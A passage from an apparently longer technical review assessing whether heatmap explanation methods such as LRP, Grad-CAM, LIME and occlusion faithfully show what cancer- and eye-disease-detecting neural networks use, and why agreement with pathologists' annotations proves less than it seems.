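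The results for squared gradients count against saliency maps on slides, but the benchmark didn't include Excitation Backprop or learned masks. Its maps also explain only the aggregator, so they show which tiles mattered but not which cells inside them. A map can also be faithful to a poor model. The tumour detectors were almost perfect, but the models that predicted a mutation in the TP53 gene reached an area under the curve of only 0.62 to 0.71, where 0.5 is chance.

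*xMIL*, an earlier paper from the same group, adapted LRP to slide-level models and tested it on three toy problems and four slide datasets. The 2026 benchmark adds a check against a measurement that doesn't depend on a pathologist. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues took four breast-cancer slides on which gene activity had been measured at many positions, and trained a transformer to predict the total activity in regions of up to 10 by 10 tiles, without giving it the location of the activity within each region.

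On three of the four slides, the maps from Single, LRP and integrated gradients had correlations of 0.54 to 0.78 with the measured activity of the gene FASN. For ERBB2, the correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.64. Attention maps did worse for both genes. The more faithful methods also matched measured gene activity better, though two genes and four slides are a small sample.

### Replacing occlusion in a prostate-cancer detector

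Occlusion is slow because it runs the network again for every patch it covers. It took 30 to 90 minutes per slide with an existing prostate-cancer detector, a VGG-16 network that decides whether the centre of a 512-by-512-pixel tile contains cancer. In *Beyond Occlusion*, Krebs, Obdržálek and colleagues (2025) looked for a faster method for this detector and considered four that need only one pass through the network. Three of them, CAM, GradCAM++ and HiResCAM, build a coarse map from a late convolutional layer, and the fourth is a form of LRP.

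They compared the methods on computing time and memory, faithfulness under ROAD, overlap with a pathologist's outlines, and similarity to the occlusion maps. A pathologist then reviewed the maps from CAM and HiResCAM. These are the times for one slide with 1,499 tiles:

| Method | Minutes per slide | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.99 | 1.1 GB |
| GradCAM++ | 2.19 | 1.6 GB |
| HiResCAM | 2.20 | 1.6 GB |
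| LRP | 2.98 | 2.5 GB |
| Occlusion | 26.87 | 36.3 GB |

Krebs and colleagues chose HiResCAM, which was about twelve times as fast as occlusion in this comparison. Their own implementation cut the time for all 87 slides from 3.3 days to 2 hours.

The evidence on faithfulness is less clear. Under ROAD, the three CAM methods did much better than occlusion, which did better than LRP. The apparent conflict with the slide benchmark may arise because LRP ranked whole tiles there and pixels here, and because Krebs and colleagues had replaced one of LRP's usual rules to get visually sharper maps. ROAD's blurriness bias may also have favoured the coarse CAM maps.

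Similarity to occlusion is a questionable criterion too. They included it because earlier work on the same detector had found that occlusion maps made sense to pathologists. But if HiResCAM is more faithful than occlusion, closely resembling it isn't obviously an advantage.

The pathologist found that both CAM and HiResCAM picked up the known cancer patterns. HiResCAM was more sensitive to some of them, such as enlarged nuclei with a pale halo, but also produced many more false positives. A false positive could mean that the map is wrong or that the network did respond to healthy tissue there. Covering the spot and running the network again would help tell which.

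## Do the highlighted regions coincide with tumour cells?

Krebs and colleagues asked a pathologist to judge by eye whether heatmaps highlighted cancer. A numerical score makes it easier to compare methods, but it depends on what the pathologist marked (single cells, or the outlines of nuclei or of a whole tumour) and on how the researchers decide, from the heatmap, whether each point counts as highlighted.

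### Scoring cells and scoring areas

If the pathologist has marked individual cells, researchers can give each cell a value, such as the heatmap's average in a small circle around it, and count every cell above a chosen threshold as detected. For each possible threshold, a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of tumour cells detected against the share of other cells wrongly detected. The area under this curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen tumour cell has a higher value than a randomly chosen other cell, with ties counting as half.

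Suppose three tumour cells have heatmap values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and two immune cells have values of 0.4 and 0.1. The tumour cell has the higher value in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. A heatmap whose values are unrelated to cell type has an AUC of about 0.5, whatever the proportion of tumour cells. The AUC depends only on the values at the annotated cells, so a heatmap could highlight the connective tissue between them without lowering its AUC.

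The usual measures for outlines are intersection over union (IoU), which is the overlap score from the box tests, and the Dice index. Dice is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, which equals 2·IoU/(1 + IoU). Researchers usually apply a threshold to the heatmap first, and the choice of threshold can affect the score more than the heatmap does.

In the following table, a perfect map ranks every tumour pixel above every other pixel, and a random map ranks the pixels by chance:

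| Tumour's share of the tile | Share of pixels kept | IoU, perfect map | IoU, random map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 60% | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| 80% | 10% | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 60% | 0.75 | 0.52 |

With 60% of the pixels kept, a random map on a tile that is mostly tumour scores 0.52, about three times the score of a perfect map on a tile with 10% tumour. An overlap score therefore means little unless we know what a random map would score on the same tiles.

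### Cell by cell in three tumour types

Hägele and colleagues scored their heatmaps cell by cell. For each tumour type, they retrained a copy of a GoogLeNet, originally trained on photographs, to decide whether a tile contains tumour. On patients held out of training, the networks had weighted F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.87 for melanoma, 0.95 for breast carcinoma and 0.90 for lung adenocarcinoma.

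Hägele and colleagues computed LRP heatmaps for the tiles and assembled them into maps of the larger annotated fields. They divided all the maps by one common maximum, so tiles with strong evidence for tumour kept their higher values. They scored each annotated cell by the average relevance in a circle the size of a typical cancer cell, counting negative relevance as zero. Cancer cells made up 2,247 of the 3,961 annotated cells in the melanoma images, 820 of 1,803 in the breast images and 1,650 of 2,722 in the lung images.

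The AUC was clearly above 0.5 for all three tumour types. Maps with random values, generated 100 times as a check, had AUCs within 0.0002 of 0.5. The breast and lung maps had similar ROC curves and high AUCs. Relevance was highest on the nuclei, especially the nucleoli and the nuclear membrane, and on the cytoplasm, all of which pathologists also look at.

The melanoma maps were less accurate. Hägele and colleagues traced the problem to two of the five melanoma fields, where lymphocytes (a type of immune cell) had moved into the tumour. The lymphocytes received small but positive relevance, so a low threshold counted them as tumour. Without those two fields, the melanoma AUC rose to 94%, but this figure covers only the easier fields. Tile labels don't distinguish lymphocytes from the tumour cells around them. We can't tell from the AUC whether the network learned to treat lymphocytes as weak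 evidence for tumour or the method spread relevance to them from nearby cells.

Scoring every cancer cell assumes that an ideal classifier uses all of them. Hägele and colleagues argue that tissue varies so much across a slide that a reliable classifier would need to respond to every occurrence. But a classifier whose score reaches its maximum at one cluster of tumour cells can also be accurate. They acknowledge that the surrounding tissue and the arrangement of cells also matter for diagnosis, but they scored only the cells because a heatmap doesn't show such relationships clearly.

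The training procedure affects the maps even when the explanation method stays the same. For melanoma, a network trained on equal numbers of tumour and non-tumour tiles had nearly the same F1 score as one trained on 80% tumour tiles (0.92 and 0.93). The second network found more of the tumour tiles (recall of 0.92 versus 0.88) but raised more false alarms (precision of 0.95 versus 0.97). Its heatmaps contained almost only positive relevance, whereas those of the balanced network contained both positive and negative relevance. It also detected more of the cancer cells on the cell-level ROC curve.

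### How close the maps are to Excitation Backprop

Hägele and colleagues used the αβ rule with α = 1 and β = 0 in the convolutional layers. After a ReLU this is the z+ rule, so these layers share out relevance exactly as Excitation Backprop does. In the fully connected layer at the top they used the ε rule with ε = 1:

R(j) = Σ_i a_j·w_ji / (z_i + ε·sign(z_i)) · R(i), where z_i = Σ_k a_k·w_ki

This is the basic LRP rule with a constant added to the denominator. It keeps negative contributions, which Excitation Backprop discards.

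In the three-region network, the top layer contributes 6 through h1 and −2 through h2, so the score is 4. The ε rule multiplies each contribution by 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, which gives 4.8 and −1.6. The z+ rule then divides these values among the regions to produce the final map, (2.4, 1.6, −0.8).

Excitation Backprop can produce the same map if its maps for "tumour" and "not tumour" are weighted before one is subtracted from the other. The "tumour" map is (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the "not tumour" map is (0, 0.5, 0.5). Multiplying the first by 4.8 and the second by 1.6, then subtracting the second from the first, gives (2.4, 1.6, −0.8). The maps in this experiment are therefore contrastive Excitation Backprop maps with each side weighted by its contribution to the score, whereas Zhang and colleagues weight both sides equally.

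That difference matters when the trained weights change. If the top weights are (0.5, −4) instead of (2, −1), the plain and contrastive Excitation Backprop maps stay the same, but this LRP map becomes about (0.7, −2.8, −3.5). The negative values mean that regions 2 and 3 now count against tumour.

Hägele and colleagues also carried the calculation down to the pixels, whereas Excitation Backprop usually stops at a middle layer. Their result is good evidence that the z+ rule, applied in the convolutional layers of a GoogLeNet, can single out tumour cells. It doesn't show how well the unweighted contrastive map or a coarse map from a middle layer would do on the same cells.

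They argue that pixel-level maps are better for tissue because a coarse map can miss small structures. To illustrate this, they divided one image into nine tiles and compared three heatmaps. The first showed the network's tumour probability for each tile. The second, from Grad-CAM, located the evidence more precisely, but only on the coarse grid of the last convolutional layer. The third, from LRP, had a value for every pixel.

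Hägele and colleagues expect the advantages of their maps to hold for any heatmap of similar resolution, since their analyses use no other property of LRP. This seems too optimistic. Gradient saliency maps also have a value for every pixel, but they measure sensitivity and discard the sign, so they could rank the cells quite differently.

### Faults in the training data

The same heatmaps can show when a network hasn't learned to recognise tumour cells properly. Hägele and colleagues tested this by training networks on data with known faults.

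One fault was that the labels for 2,116 tiles from a breast-cancer dataset described only the cell at the centre of each tile. A network trained on these tiles without random shifts concentrated its relevance on the centre. It did well on test tiles labelled in the same way but sometimes missed cancer elsewhere in a tile. Training on random 120-by-120-pixel crops spread the relevance more evenly and raised the cell-level AUC by 5%.

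This fault is easy to miss because a map that highlights the central cell looks correct if that cell is a tumour cell. It becomes visible when the map leaves other tumour cells in the same tile blank, or when the average of many tiles' maps has a bright spot in the middle.

The next deliberately added fault was a 5-by-5-pixel square in the top left corner of every cancer tile, in a colour close to that of stained tissue. The square covers 25 of 40,000 pixels and is hardly visible in some tiles. The network reached 100% accuracy on test tiles with the same marks, and its heatmaps highlighted the corner. Because the network relied on the square, correct heatmaps would have shown low agreement with the pathologist's annotations.

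The last fault was a gap in the training data. They trained a melanoma network without examples of necrosis (dead tissue), which is common on slides but isn't part of the distinction they wanted the network to learn. They then used five fields that contained necrosis to compare it with a network trained on all the tissue. The first network gave positive relevance for cancer to half of the necrotic regions, and its values varied widely between regions, while the other network's values were fairly constant.

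These experiments show that a heatmap of a single tile can reveal a fault that testing misses when the test set has the same fault. But the researchers introduced or selected each fault themselves, so they knew what to look for. The corner square is also an easy case, because nothing else would explain a heatmap that highlights a small mark in a fixed place. Hägele and colleagues mention a harder case, in which most tumour tiles contain lymphocytes and few healthy tiles do. The network might then learn to detect lymphocytes instead of tumour cells. The two lie so close together that a coarse heatmap would look almost the same either way.

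### Overlap with four types of nuclei

In *Evaluation and Comparison of CNN Visual Explanations for Histopathology*, Graziani, Lompech and colleagues (2020) measured how much heatmaps overlap with the outlines of neoplastic (tumour), inflammatory, epithelial and connective-tissue nuclei. For comparison, they repeated the measurement on an untrained network with random weights.

They trained an Inception V3 network to recognise tumour in 224-by-224-pixel tiles from breast tissue and from lymph nodes of breast-cancer patients. It reached an accuracy of 0.80 and an AUC of 0.85 on the test tiles. They compared Grad-CAM with two closely related methods, CAM and Grad-CAM++, and with LIME. LIME divides an image into patches of similar pixels, hides random combinations of them, and fits a linear model that predicts the network's output from which patches are visible. A patch's weight in this model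 measures its importance.

On 100 tiles with at least one neoplastic nucleus, the regions highlighted by every method overlapped most with the neoplastic nuclei. Those nuclei also outnumbered the other types, so the overlap may not reflect agreement with pathologists. The overlap was only slightly lower with the random network, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Training had therefore not measurably moved the highlighted regions towards tumour nuclei.

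The Grad-CAM-type maps passed the randomisation test, so a map can depend on the trained weights without being measurably closer to the tumour nuclei than an untrained network's map.

The measurement was not very sensitive, though. The researchers set the threshold so that on average 60% of the pixels counted as highlighted, which narrows the gap between the scores of good and bad maps. If neoplastic nuclei cover a fifth of a tile, a perfect map scores 0.33 at this threshold and a random one 0.18. The maps from the last convolutional layer are also too coarse to follow the outline of a nucleus. The network misclassified one tile in five, so it may have relied on tumour nuclei less than the networks of Hägele and colleagues did. The result is therefore weak evidence that heatmaps in general can't find tumour nuclei, though it is a good reason to distrust overlap scores without a baseline.

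### LIME with nuclei as the patches

The LIME maps in that experiment also varied with the random seed and the number of patches, and the settings that made them repeatable made them hard to interpret. In *Sharpening Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations for Histopathology*, Graziani, Palatnik de Sousa and colleagues (2021) introduced Sharp-LIME, which replaces the automatic patches with the outlines of the nuclei and divides the background into nine squares. It can use outlines from a second network trained to find nuclei, and takes about 10 seconds per tile with 200 altered images.

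They again used an Inception V3, which had an AUC of 0.82 on tiles from sources used in training and 0.87 on tiles from a separate source. Neoplastic nuclei had an average weight of 0.022 (standard deviation 0.03), compared with −0.018 (0.05) for the background squares. Neoplastic nuclei also had significantly higher weights than the other types of nuclei, so hiding them tended to lower this network's tumour prediction more than hiding other nuclei did. But the standard deviations are larger than the averages, so a single nucleus's weight doesn't reliably indicate its type.

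The Sharp-LIME values fell almost to zero when the network had random weights, and the difference was significant. This doesn't directly contradict the 2020 result, because the earlier test measured where the highest values lie, after a threshold that removes their scale, while the later one measured how large the values are. An untrained network whose output barely changes when a nucleus disappears will have small values everywhere. The comparison between types of nuclei is the stronger evidence.

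Sharp-LIME was more stable than standard LIME, but its top patch was only moderately reliable and the order of the rest was mostly noise. Across random seeds, the average rank correlation between the orderings of all patches was 0.18, compared with 0.015 for standard LIME. For the most important patch, the intraclass correlation, which measures agreement between repeated runs, was 0.62, compared with 0.38 for standard LIME.

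Three of five digital pathology experts found the new maps easier to understand than standard LIME and Grad-CAM maps, and two said the maps increased their confidence in the model. Part of the appeal is the sharp outlines, which come from the nuclei annotations and not from the classifier. Like occlusion, LIME has to fill in the regions it removes. Here it fills them with black, and the network may respond to a black shape in place of a nucleus as it would to an unusually dark nucleus, which is a sign of cancer.

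### Overlap with tumour outlines

Rony, Belharbi and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Weakly-Supervised Learning Methods for Classification and Localization in Histology Images*, compared heatmaps with the outlines of whole tumour regions. They trained ResNet-18 networks on tiles from CAMELYON16, a collection of lymph-node slides in which pathologists had outlined breast-cancer metastases. The networks saw only the tile labels and classified more than 98% of 512-by-512-pixel test tiles correctly. For comparison, the researchers trained a U-Net, a network that labels every pixel, on the outlines themselves. These are the Dice scores for tiles of that size:

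| Method | All test tiles | Only tiles with metastases |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Deep MIL | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| U-Net trained on outlines | 0.78 | 0.71 |

Deep MIL, a form of multiple instance learning that weights positions within the tile, scored almost as high as the U-Net on tiles with metastases. But Rony and colleagues found that it tended to mark tumour all over the image, and its score fell sharply when tiles without tumour were included. The scores on metastatic tiles alone are not very informative, because if tumour fills half a tile, marking the entire tile already gives a Dice score of 0.67.

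On a second dataset, of glands in the colon, the classifier labelled more than 99% of images correctly, while Grad-CAM had a Dice score of 0.68 and the U-Net 0.91. The outlines in this dataset follow both benign and malignant glands, so the scores measure how well the methods find glands rather than tumour cells.

The main error on both datasets was highlighting too large an area. Rony and colleagues suggest that this happens partly because tumour and healthy tissue resemble each other more than an object in a photograph resembles its background. They also attribute it to the averaging step near the network's output, which during training rewards a high tumour score at every position in a tumour tile. If they are right, Grad-CAM could be correctly showing that the network responds to the whole tile. High classification accuracy would then be compatible with poor agreement between the highlighted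 regions and the tumour, because training never required the network to separate the tumour from its surroundings.

### Two networks looking at the same tile

*Explainable convolutional neural networks for assessing head and neck cancer histopathology* (2023) used tissue from 101 patients with squamous cell carcinoma. It compared two models built on EfficientNet-B0, a convolutional network. One was a classifier that labels whole tiles, and the other was a segmentation network that labels each pixel. On tiles from 21 held-out patients, the classifier was 89.9% accurate, and the segmentation network was 85.9% accurate when its pixel labels were converted to tile labels.

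The researchers computed Grad-CAM maps and maps from HR-CAM, which combines the activations of several layers for higher resolution. In the correctly classified tumour tiles they inspected, the classifier's maps emphasised tumour cells with dark, enlarged or irregular nuclei. Dividing cells didn't seem to matter, although pathologists often consider them. In healthy tiles, HR-CAM highlighted neighbouring epithelial nuclei in a regular pattern.

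The paper concludes that both networks rely on features that agree with a pathologist's opinion, but it bases this on looking at examples, mostly of correct predictions. A stricter test would count how often the highlights fall on tumour cells. The annotations don't allow this because the "tumour" outlines include the surrounding connective tissue and few tiles contain both classes.

Comparing the maps with each other is more informative. For the classifier, the most common correlation between a tile's Grad-CAM and HR-CAM maps was 0.70, which the paper takes as a sign that the explanations are reliable. But both methods use the activations of the same network, so they could easily share an error. For the segmentation network, the most common correlation was only 0.37. When the same method was compared across the two networks, it was 0.23 for Grad-CAM and 0.57 for HR-CAM.

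On some tiles, the two networks' Grad-CAM maps were negatively correlated, so one tended to be bright where the other was dark. In one tile of carcinoma, the segmentation network labelled 65% of the pixels as tumour and its map highlighted the tumour cells. The classifier called the tile healthy, and its map highlighted cells that closely resembled normal epithelium. In another tile, the classifier's map highlighted a blood vessel, and the classifier again missed the cancer that the segmentation network found.

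The networks gave different answers, so faithful Grad-CAM maps for them should probably differ too, and their disagreement isn't a failure of the method. In these cases, the maps suggest why the classifier went wrong, and covering the blood vessel would test that explanation. Because the correlations are low, a good match for one network is weak evidence of a good match for another, even if the two share most of their design and training data.

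### A check on retinal images

None of these experiments scored the plain gradient against expert annotations. *Clinical Validation of Saliency Maps for Understanding Deep Neural Networks in Ophthalmology* (Ayhan, Kümmerle and colleagues, 2021) did so for images of the eye, as part of a comparison of 14 methods.

They trained networks to detect two eye diseases. Diabetic retinopathy damages the retina's blood vessels, and the networks looked for it in photographs of the back of the eye. Active macular degeneration shows up as fluid, and the networks looked for it in cross-sectional scans. For each disease they trained five ResNet-50 and five Inception V3 networks, then averaged the maps from the five networks of each architecture. Clinicians had outlined the signs of disease on 81 photographs and on the 52 scans used in the comparison.

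The gradient maps were nearly the same as the saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues. They also used absolute values, but added the colour channels together. The 14 methods also included LRP with the z+ rule applied in every layer down to the pixels, without a contrastive step. None of the methods used learned masks.

Ayhan and colleagues measured the match with a form of the Dice index that needs no threshold. They also ran a removal test that replaced patches with random noise, and entered the clinicians' outlines in it as if they were a heatmap. The table gives ranks averaged over both network types, with 1 the best:

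| Map | Match, retinopathy (of 14) | Match, macular degeneration (of 14) | Removal, retinopathy (of 15) | Removal, macular degeneration (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backprop | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad | 2 | 8 | 15 | 10 |
| z+ rule | 8 | 4 | 9 | 12 |
| Gradient | 10 | 13 | 10 | 13 |
| Deconvnet | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Clinicians' outlines | – | – | 4 | 15 |

Many methods with neighbouring ranks don't differ significantly. In retinopathy, for example, only Guided Backprop and SmoothGrad clearly matched the outlines better than the rest. The z+ rule matched them better than the gradient on both diseases, and for macular degeneration it didn't differ significantly from Guided Backprop.

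SmoothGrad's retinopathy maps had the second-best match with the clinicians, yet removing their highest-ranked regions had less effect than with any other method. Ayhan and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad often highlighted blood vessels and captured fewer of the lesions than Guided Backprop did.

The clinicians' outlines did well in the removal test for retinopathy, but came last for macular degeneration. Removing the outlined fluid lowered the networks' output at first, but then the curve followed the one for random removal. The heatmaps also highlighted regions that mattered but that the clinicians hadn't marked, particularly around the fovea (the centre of sharp vision). Fluid can change the shape of the fovea, so the networks were probably using a real consequence of the disease. Random noise can also do damage of its own, which may explain part of the difference.

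The match scores are somewhat inflated for every method, because Ayhan and colleagues enlarged each method's highlighted areas by the amount that gave the best match with the outlines used for scoring. Enlarging them helped with large lesions but made the marks around tiny ones too big. They also acknowledge that they largely neglected variation between clinicians.

Guided Backprop's success is harder to interpret, because its maps barely changed in the 2018 randomisation tests when the top layers were randomised. Ayhan and colleagues discuss this insensitivity and still recommend the method as a starting point for retinal images. But many retinal lesions are small spots with sharp edges, and a method that mostly highlights edges would tend to mark them regardless of what the last layers had learned. Ayhan and colleagues didn't include an edge detector among their 14 methods, which would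 have tested this directly.

### Evidence for the three methods themselves

Most of this evidence concerns relatives of the three methods:

| Study | Images | Heatmaps scored or inspected | Closest of the three methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hägele and colleagues | Three tumour types | LRP with z+ in the convolutional layers | Excitation Backprop, with a different rule at the top |
| Graziani and colleagues, 2020 | Breast tissue and lymph nodes | CAM, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, LIME | Perturbation, for LIME only |
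| Graziani and colleagues, 2021 | Breast tissue and lymph nodes | LIME with nuclei as patches | Perturbation |
| Rony and colleagues | Lymph nodes and colon | CAM, Grad-CAM and related methods | None |
| Head-and-neck study, 2023 | Squamous cell carcinoma | Grad-CAM, HR-CAM | None |
| Ayhan and colleagues | Retina | 14 methods, including the gradient and z+ | Saliency maps and Excitation Backprop |

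None of these studies compares saliency maps, Excitation Backprop and learned masks on the same tumour slides. Rony and colleagues describe Excitation Backprop but chose Grad-CAM for their experiments, partly because methods that work backward through the network can require a lot of computation on large images. Hägele and colleagues mention an earlier comparison by Korbar and colleagues (2017), who applied several gradient-based methods to slides of colorectal polyps and measured how well the results matched regions that experts had marked. However, Korbar and colleagues drew rectangles around the relevant pixels, so their measurement was too coarse to distinguish individual cells.

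The evidence from tumour tissue therefore bears fairly closely on Excitation Backprop, since the best-documented cell-level result relied mostly on the z+ rule. The evidence for saliency maps comes from the retina, where they agreed poorly with clinicians. Like learned masks, LIME hides parts of the image, but it doesn't search for a smallest region, so its results are weak evidence of how well such a search would find tumour cells.

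The networks are also older than those now common in pathology. All six studies used convolutional networks, whereas the encoders in the 2026 slide benchmark are vision transformers, on which both the gradient and the z+ rule behave differently. The cell-level agreement that Hägele and colleagues found on a GoogLeNet may therefore not carry over to these newer networks.

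## What a match with the expert does and does not show

When a heatmap lands on tumour cells, as the maps of Hägele and colleagues did, people often conclude that the network recognises cancer the way a pathologist does. The argument has three premises:

1. The heatmap shows which region the network used.
2. A pathologist would use the same region.
3. A network that uses the same region as a pathologist also uses the same features of it.

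Therefore, the network reasons as the pathologist does.

The first premise requires a faithful map, which some methods don't reliably provide. Agreement with an expert doesn't show that a map is faithful, because a map that merely traces the dark edges of nuclei would also highlight tumour cells.

The second premise, that an annotation records the pathologist's evidence, can fail because an outline marks only where the tumour is. The pathologist may have identified it from a few cells, the arrangement of the glands or something that is missing. Healthy prostate glands, for example, have an outer layer of cells that cancerous glands lack, and an outline can't mark an absent layer.

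Eye tracking records more directly where pathologists look. In *Artificial neural networks and pathologists recognize basal cell carcinomas* (2021), Kimeswenger, Tschandl and colleagues trained an attention-based network to find basal cell carcinoma, the most common skin tumour, using 820 slides. They compared the regions the network's attention weighted most heavily with the regions pathologists looked at. The network identified tumour regions with an AUC of 0.993, a sensitivity of 0.965 and a specificity of 0.910, but the patterns it relied on differed significantly from the pathologists' (p < 10⁻⁴).

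The p-value shows that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but not how large it is. Kimeswenger and colleagues suggest that networks may uncover patterns that pathologists haven't used. But attention maps did poorly in the 2026 slide benchmark, so part of the difference could come from the map. Gaze is also an imperfect record of the evidence a pathologist uses, because they may recognise an obvious tumour at a glance and spend longer on a puzzling spot that turns out not to matter.

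### The same place for a different reason

The third premise is the weakest. Tumour tissue has many properties, such as the size, shape, texture and colour of its nuclei and how closely they are packed. A heatmap gives each location a single value, which doesn't show which of these properties the network used.

A network might measure only how darkly the nuclei are stained. Suppose that at the hospital that supplied its training slides, healthy nuclei have a darkness of 0.4 and tumour nuclei 0.7. The network labels anything above 0.55 as tumour and makes no mistakes on that hospital's slides. Its heatmap highlights only the tumour cells, and covering them removes the tumour score. The map is therefore faithful, and it highlights exactly the cells the pathologist would.

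A second hospital stains its slides 1.5 times as strongly. Its healthy nuclei have a darkness of 0.6, so the network labels them as tumour. At a third hospital the stain is only 0.7 times as strong, so tumour nuclei have a darkness of 0.49 and the network misses them all. Pathologists also look for dark nuclei, but they can compare them with healthy nuclei on the same slide and check their shape and texture, while the network has only learned a cut-off that suits one laboratory's stain.

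Suppose a network responds to the connective tissue beside the tumour. Many invasive tumours cause this tissue to grow and change, a reaction pathologists know well. The heatmap would highlight the altered tissue and not the tumour cells, so it would do badly on a cell-by-cell comparison. But because the tumour caused the change, the altered tissue is genuine evidence of a tumour and should also be useful at other hospitals, at least for tumours that cause this reaction.

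The right place and the right reason can therefore occur in any combination:

| | Sound reason | Unsound reason |
|---|---|---|
| Map highlights the tumour cells | Network uses the shape and texture of the nuclei | Network uses one laboratory's stain colour |
| Map highlights something else | Network uses the tissue reaction beside the tumour | Network uses a pen mark or a scanner's colour cast |

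Agreement scores distinguish the rows of this table, but a hospital needs to know which column its network is in.

### Benign epithelium and the malignant score

The difference between where a network looks and why it makes its prediction also matters for real networks. *Weakly supervised learning and interpretability for endometrial whole slide image diagnosis* (Mohammadi, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that classifies biopsies of the endometrium, the lining of the womb, as malignant, benign or insufficient for a diagnosis. The model learned only from slide-level labels. A ResNet-50 trained on photographs turned each 256-by-256-pixel tile into a list of numbers, and an attention-based aggregator combined the lists. The model classified 87.0% of 911 test slides correctly and detected 90.3% of the malignant ones.

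To make pixel-level heatmaps, Mohammadi and colleagues adapted Hierarchical Perturbation, which covers large squares first and then smaller ones. They compared the maps with pathologists' annotations on 129 correctly classified malignant slides. The average precision was 0.72 and the average recall 0.52, so the maps missed almost half of the annotated area on average. The F1 score, which is the same as the Dice index, was 0.59. They caution that the annotations are coarser than the maps and can include benign cells, so the annotations don't provide a true reference at this level of detail.

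The maps for benign slides are more informative. On these slides, the map for the malignant class highlighted the epithelium, the tissue that lines glands and surfaces. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, it did this so consistently that the model could be mistaken for one trained to find epithelium. Benign epithelium apparently counted towards the malignant score even on slides that the model correctly classified as benign.

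The overlap scores couldn't have shown this because they covered only malignant slides. Endometrial cancer is a tumour of the epithelium, so on those slides a program that marked all epithelium would mark much of the cancer. It could get a good score without telling malignant epithelium from benign.

Since the model is accurate on whole slides, Mohammadi and colleagues infer that it can distinguish a normal arrangement of epithelium from an abnormal one. They think it may work similarly to pathologists, who look at the complexity of the glands and the proportion of epithelium to stroma (the supporting tissue). This is possible, but the model could also be responding to the total amount of epithelium or its colour. The aggregator takes a weighted average of the tiles without recording their positions, so the model can recognise an arrangement only if it fits inside a tile.

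They also conclude that the model is highly unlikely to depend on a spurious correlation, such as the amount of tissue or differences in staining. The heatmaps don't support this conclusion, because a network that used the colour of the epithelium could produce the same maps.

Their test set provides better evidence because it included 694 slides from two staining laboratories not used in training. Accuracy on the whole test set was slightly higher than on validation slides from laboratories used in training (87.0% versus 85.6%), so the model probably doesn't depend much on one laboratory's stain. However, all the tissue came from the same four hospitals in the Glasgow area.

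### Naming the structures in the prostate

We can learn more from a heatmap if a pathologist also records which structures it highlights. Gallo, Krajňanský and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding light on the black box of a neural network*, did this with occlusion maps from the prostate-cancer detector that Krebs and colleagues later studied. They catalogued the structures pathologists use to recognise prostate cancer and estimated what share of the structures important to the network were in the catalogue.

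They trained the network on 700 slides from a cancer centre in Brno and tested it on 87 more slides from 10 patients at the same centre. To find the important regions, they covered 55-by-55-pixel squares at 400 overlapping positions in each tile and recorded how the network's output changed.

The maps highlighted several recognised signs of cancer, including glands lined by a single layer of cells, small gland openings, and dark nuclei with a pale halo. They also highlighted similar-looking structures in healthy tissue. Gallo and colleagues find this result convincing, and it does strengthen their case, because a network that used an unrelated feature of the cancer slides probably wouldn't respond to healthy glands that look cancerous. A pathologist might well confuse the two.

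Even so, the pathologist decided which structure to name. Each square was about 26 micrometres wide, enough to contain several nuclei and part of a gland's opening. Covering a square removes all of these at once, along with their colour, so a change in output doesn't show which of them the network used. The researchers also filled the squares with zeros, which Innani and colleagues advise against because it creates artefacts that don't look like tissue.

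The share of catalogued structures is also hard to interpret without a baseline, because a pathologist would often find dark nuclei or small glands at random points in a tumour too.

Gallo and colleagues conclude that the network recognises prostate cancer much as a pathologist does at medium magnification. Their results make this plausible for slides from their own centre. To show which structures the network uses, they would need to change one structure at a time and leave the rest of the tissue intact.

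### When the map and the expert disagree

If a heatmap highlights a region that the expert considers irrelevant, the map may be wrong, the network may be using a shortcut, or the network may be using valid evidence that experts overlook. Any of these could explain the basal-cell result.

To check the map, one can cover the highlighted region and see whether the score falls more than it does for an equally large region elsewhere. If it doesn't, the map may be wrong, or the same evidence may be available to the network elsewhere in the image. Covering the expert's region, both alone and together with the highlighted one, helps distinguish these cases. Innani and colleagues recommend realistic changes, such as filling in the region from neighbouring tissue or shifting its colour as a different stain would. They also recommend reporting at least one gradient-based and one perturbation-based map,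 because agreement between different methods strengthens the evidence.

If the region does matter to the network, the next step is to find out which of its properties matters. Changing the colour while keeping the structure would show whether the network measures only how dark the nuclei are. Slides from other hospitals are also useful, because a colour cast stops predicting cancer when the scanner changes, whereas a tissue reaction caused by the tumour should still predict it. Innani and colleagues note that studies rarely check whether explanations stay consistent across institutions, scanners and stains.

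A clue that predicts cancer at every hospital may still not be valid. If pathologists in many places mark suspicious areas with a pen, pen marks will predict cancer in all of them. A new clue therefore needs support from outside the network, such as a biological explanation. For example, fluid can change the fovea's shape, which would explain why the retinal networks used the area around it.

Researchers can also treat an explanation as a falsifiable hypothesis about the tissue, for example that the highlighted regions are tumour, and test it with a different experiment on the same sample. A laboratory could image an unstained section with infrared light, compute the heatmap, then stain the section and ask a pathologist to outline the tumour. It could also cut out the highlighted areas with a laser and sequence their DNA, which should contain more mutations than DNA from the rest of the tissue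 if the hypothesis is right.

This is a stricter test than judging whether a map looks reasonable, because the hypothesis can fail. It can also settle a disagreement in the network's favour, if tissue that looks healthy to a pathologist turns out to contain tumour mutations. But confirming that a region is tumour doesn't show which of its features the network used. At the first hospital, the network that measures darkness would pass both experiments. To rule out that network, we have to test a hypothesis about the feature itself, for example that the tumour score depends on the shape of the nuclei and stays the same when the stain gets darker.

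### Testing for a particular feature

Concept-based tests measure how strongly a network's output depends on a feature that people can name. In *Concept attribution*, Graziani, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2020) developed a test for measurable features, such as the area of the nuclei.

They measure the feature c(x) in a set of images and record the activations Φ(x) of one of the network's layers for each image. A linear regression then finds the direction v in which the activations change as the feature increases:

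c(x) = v·Φ(x) + error

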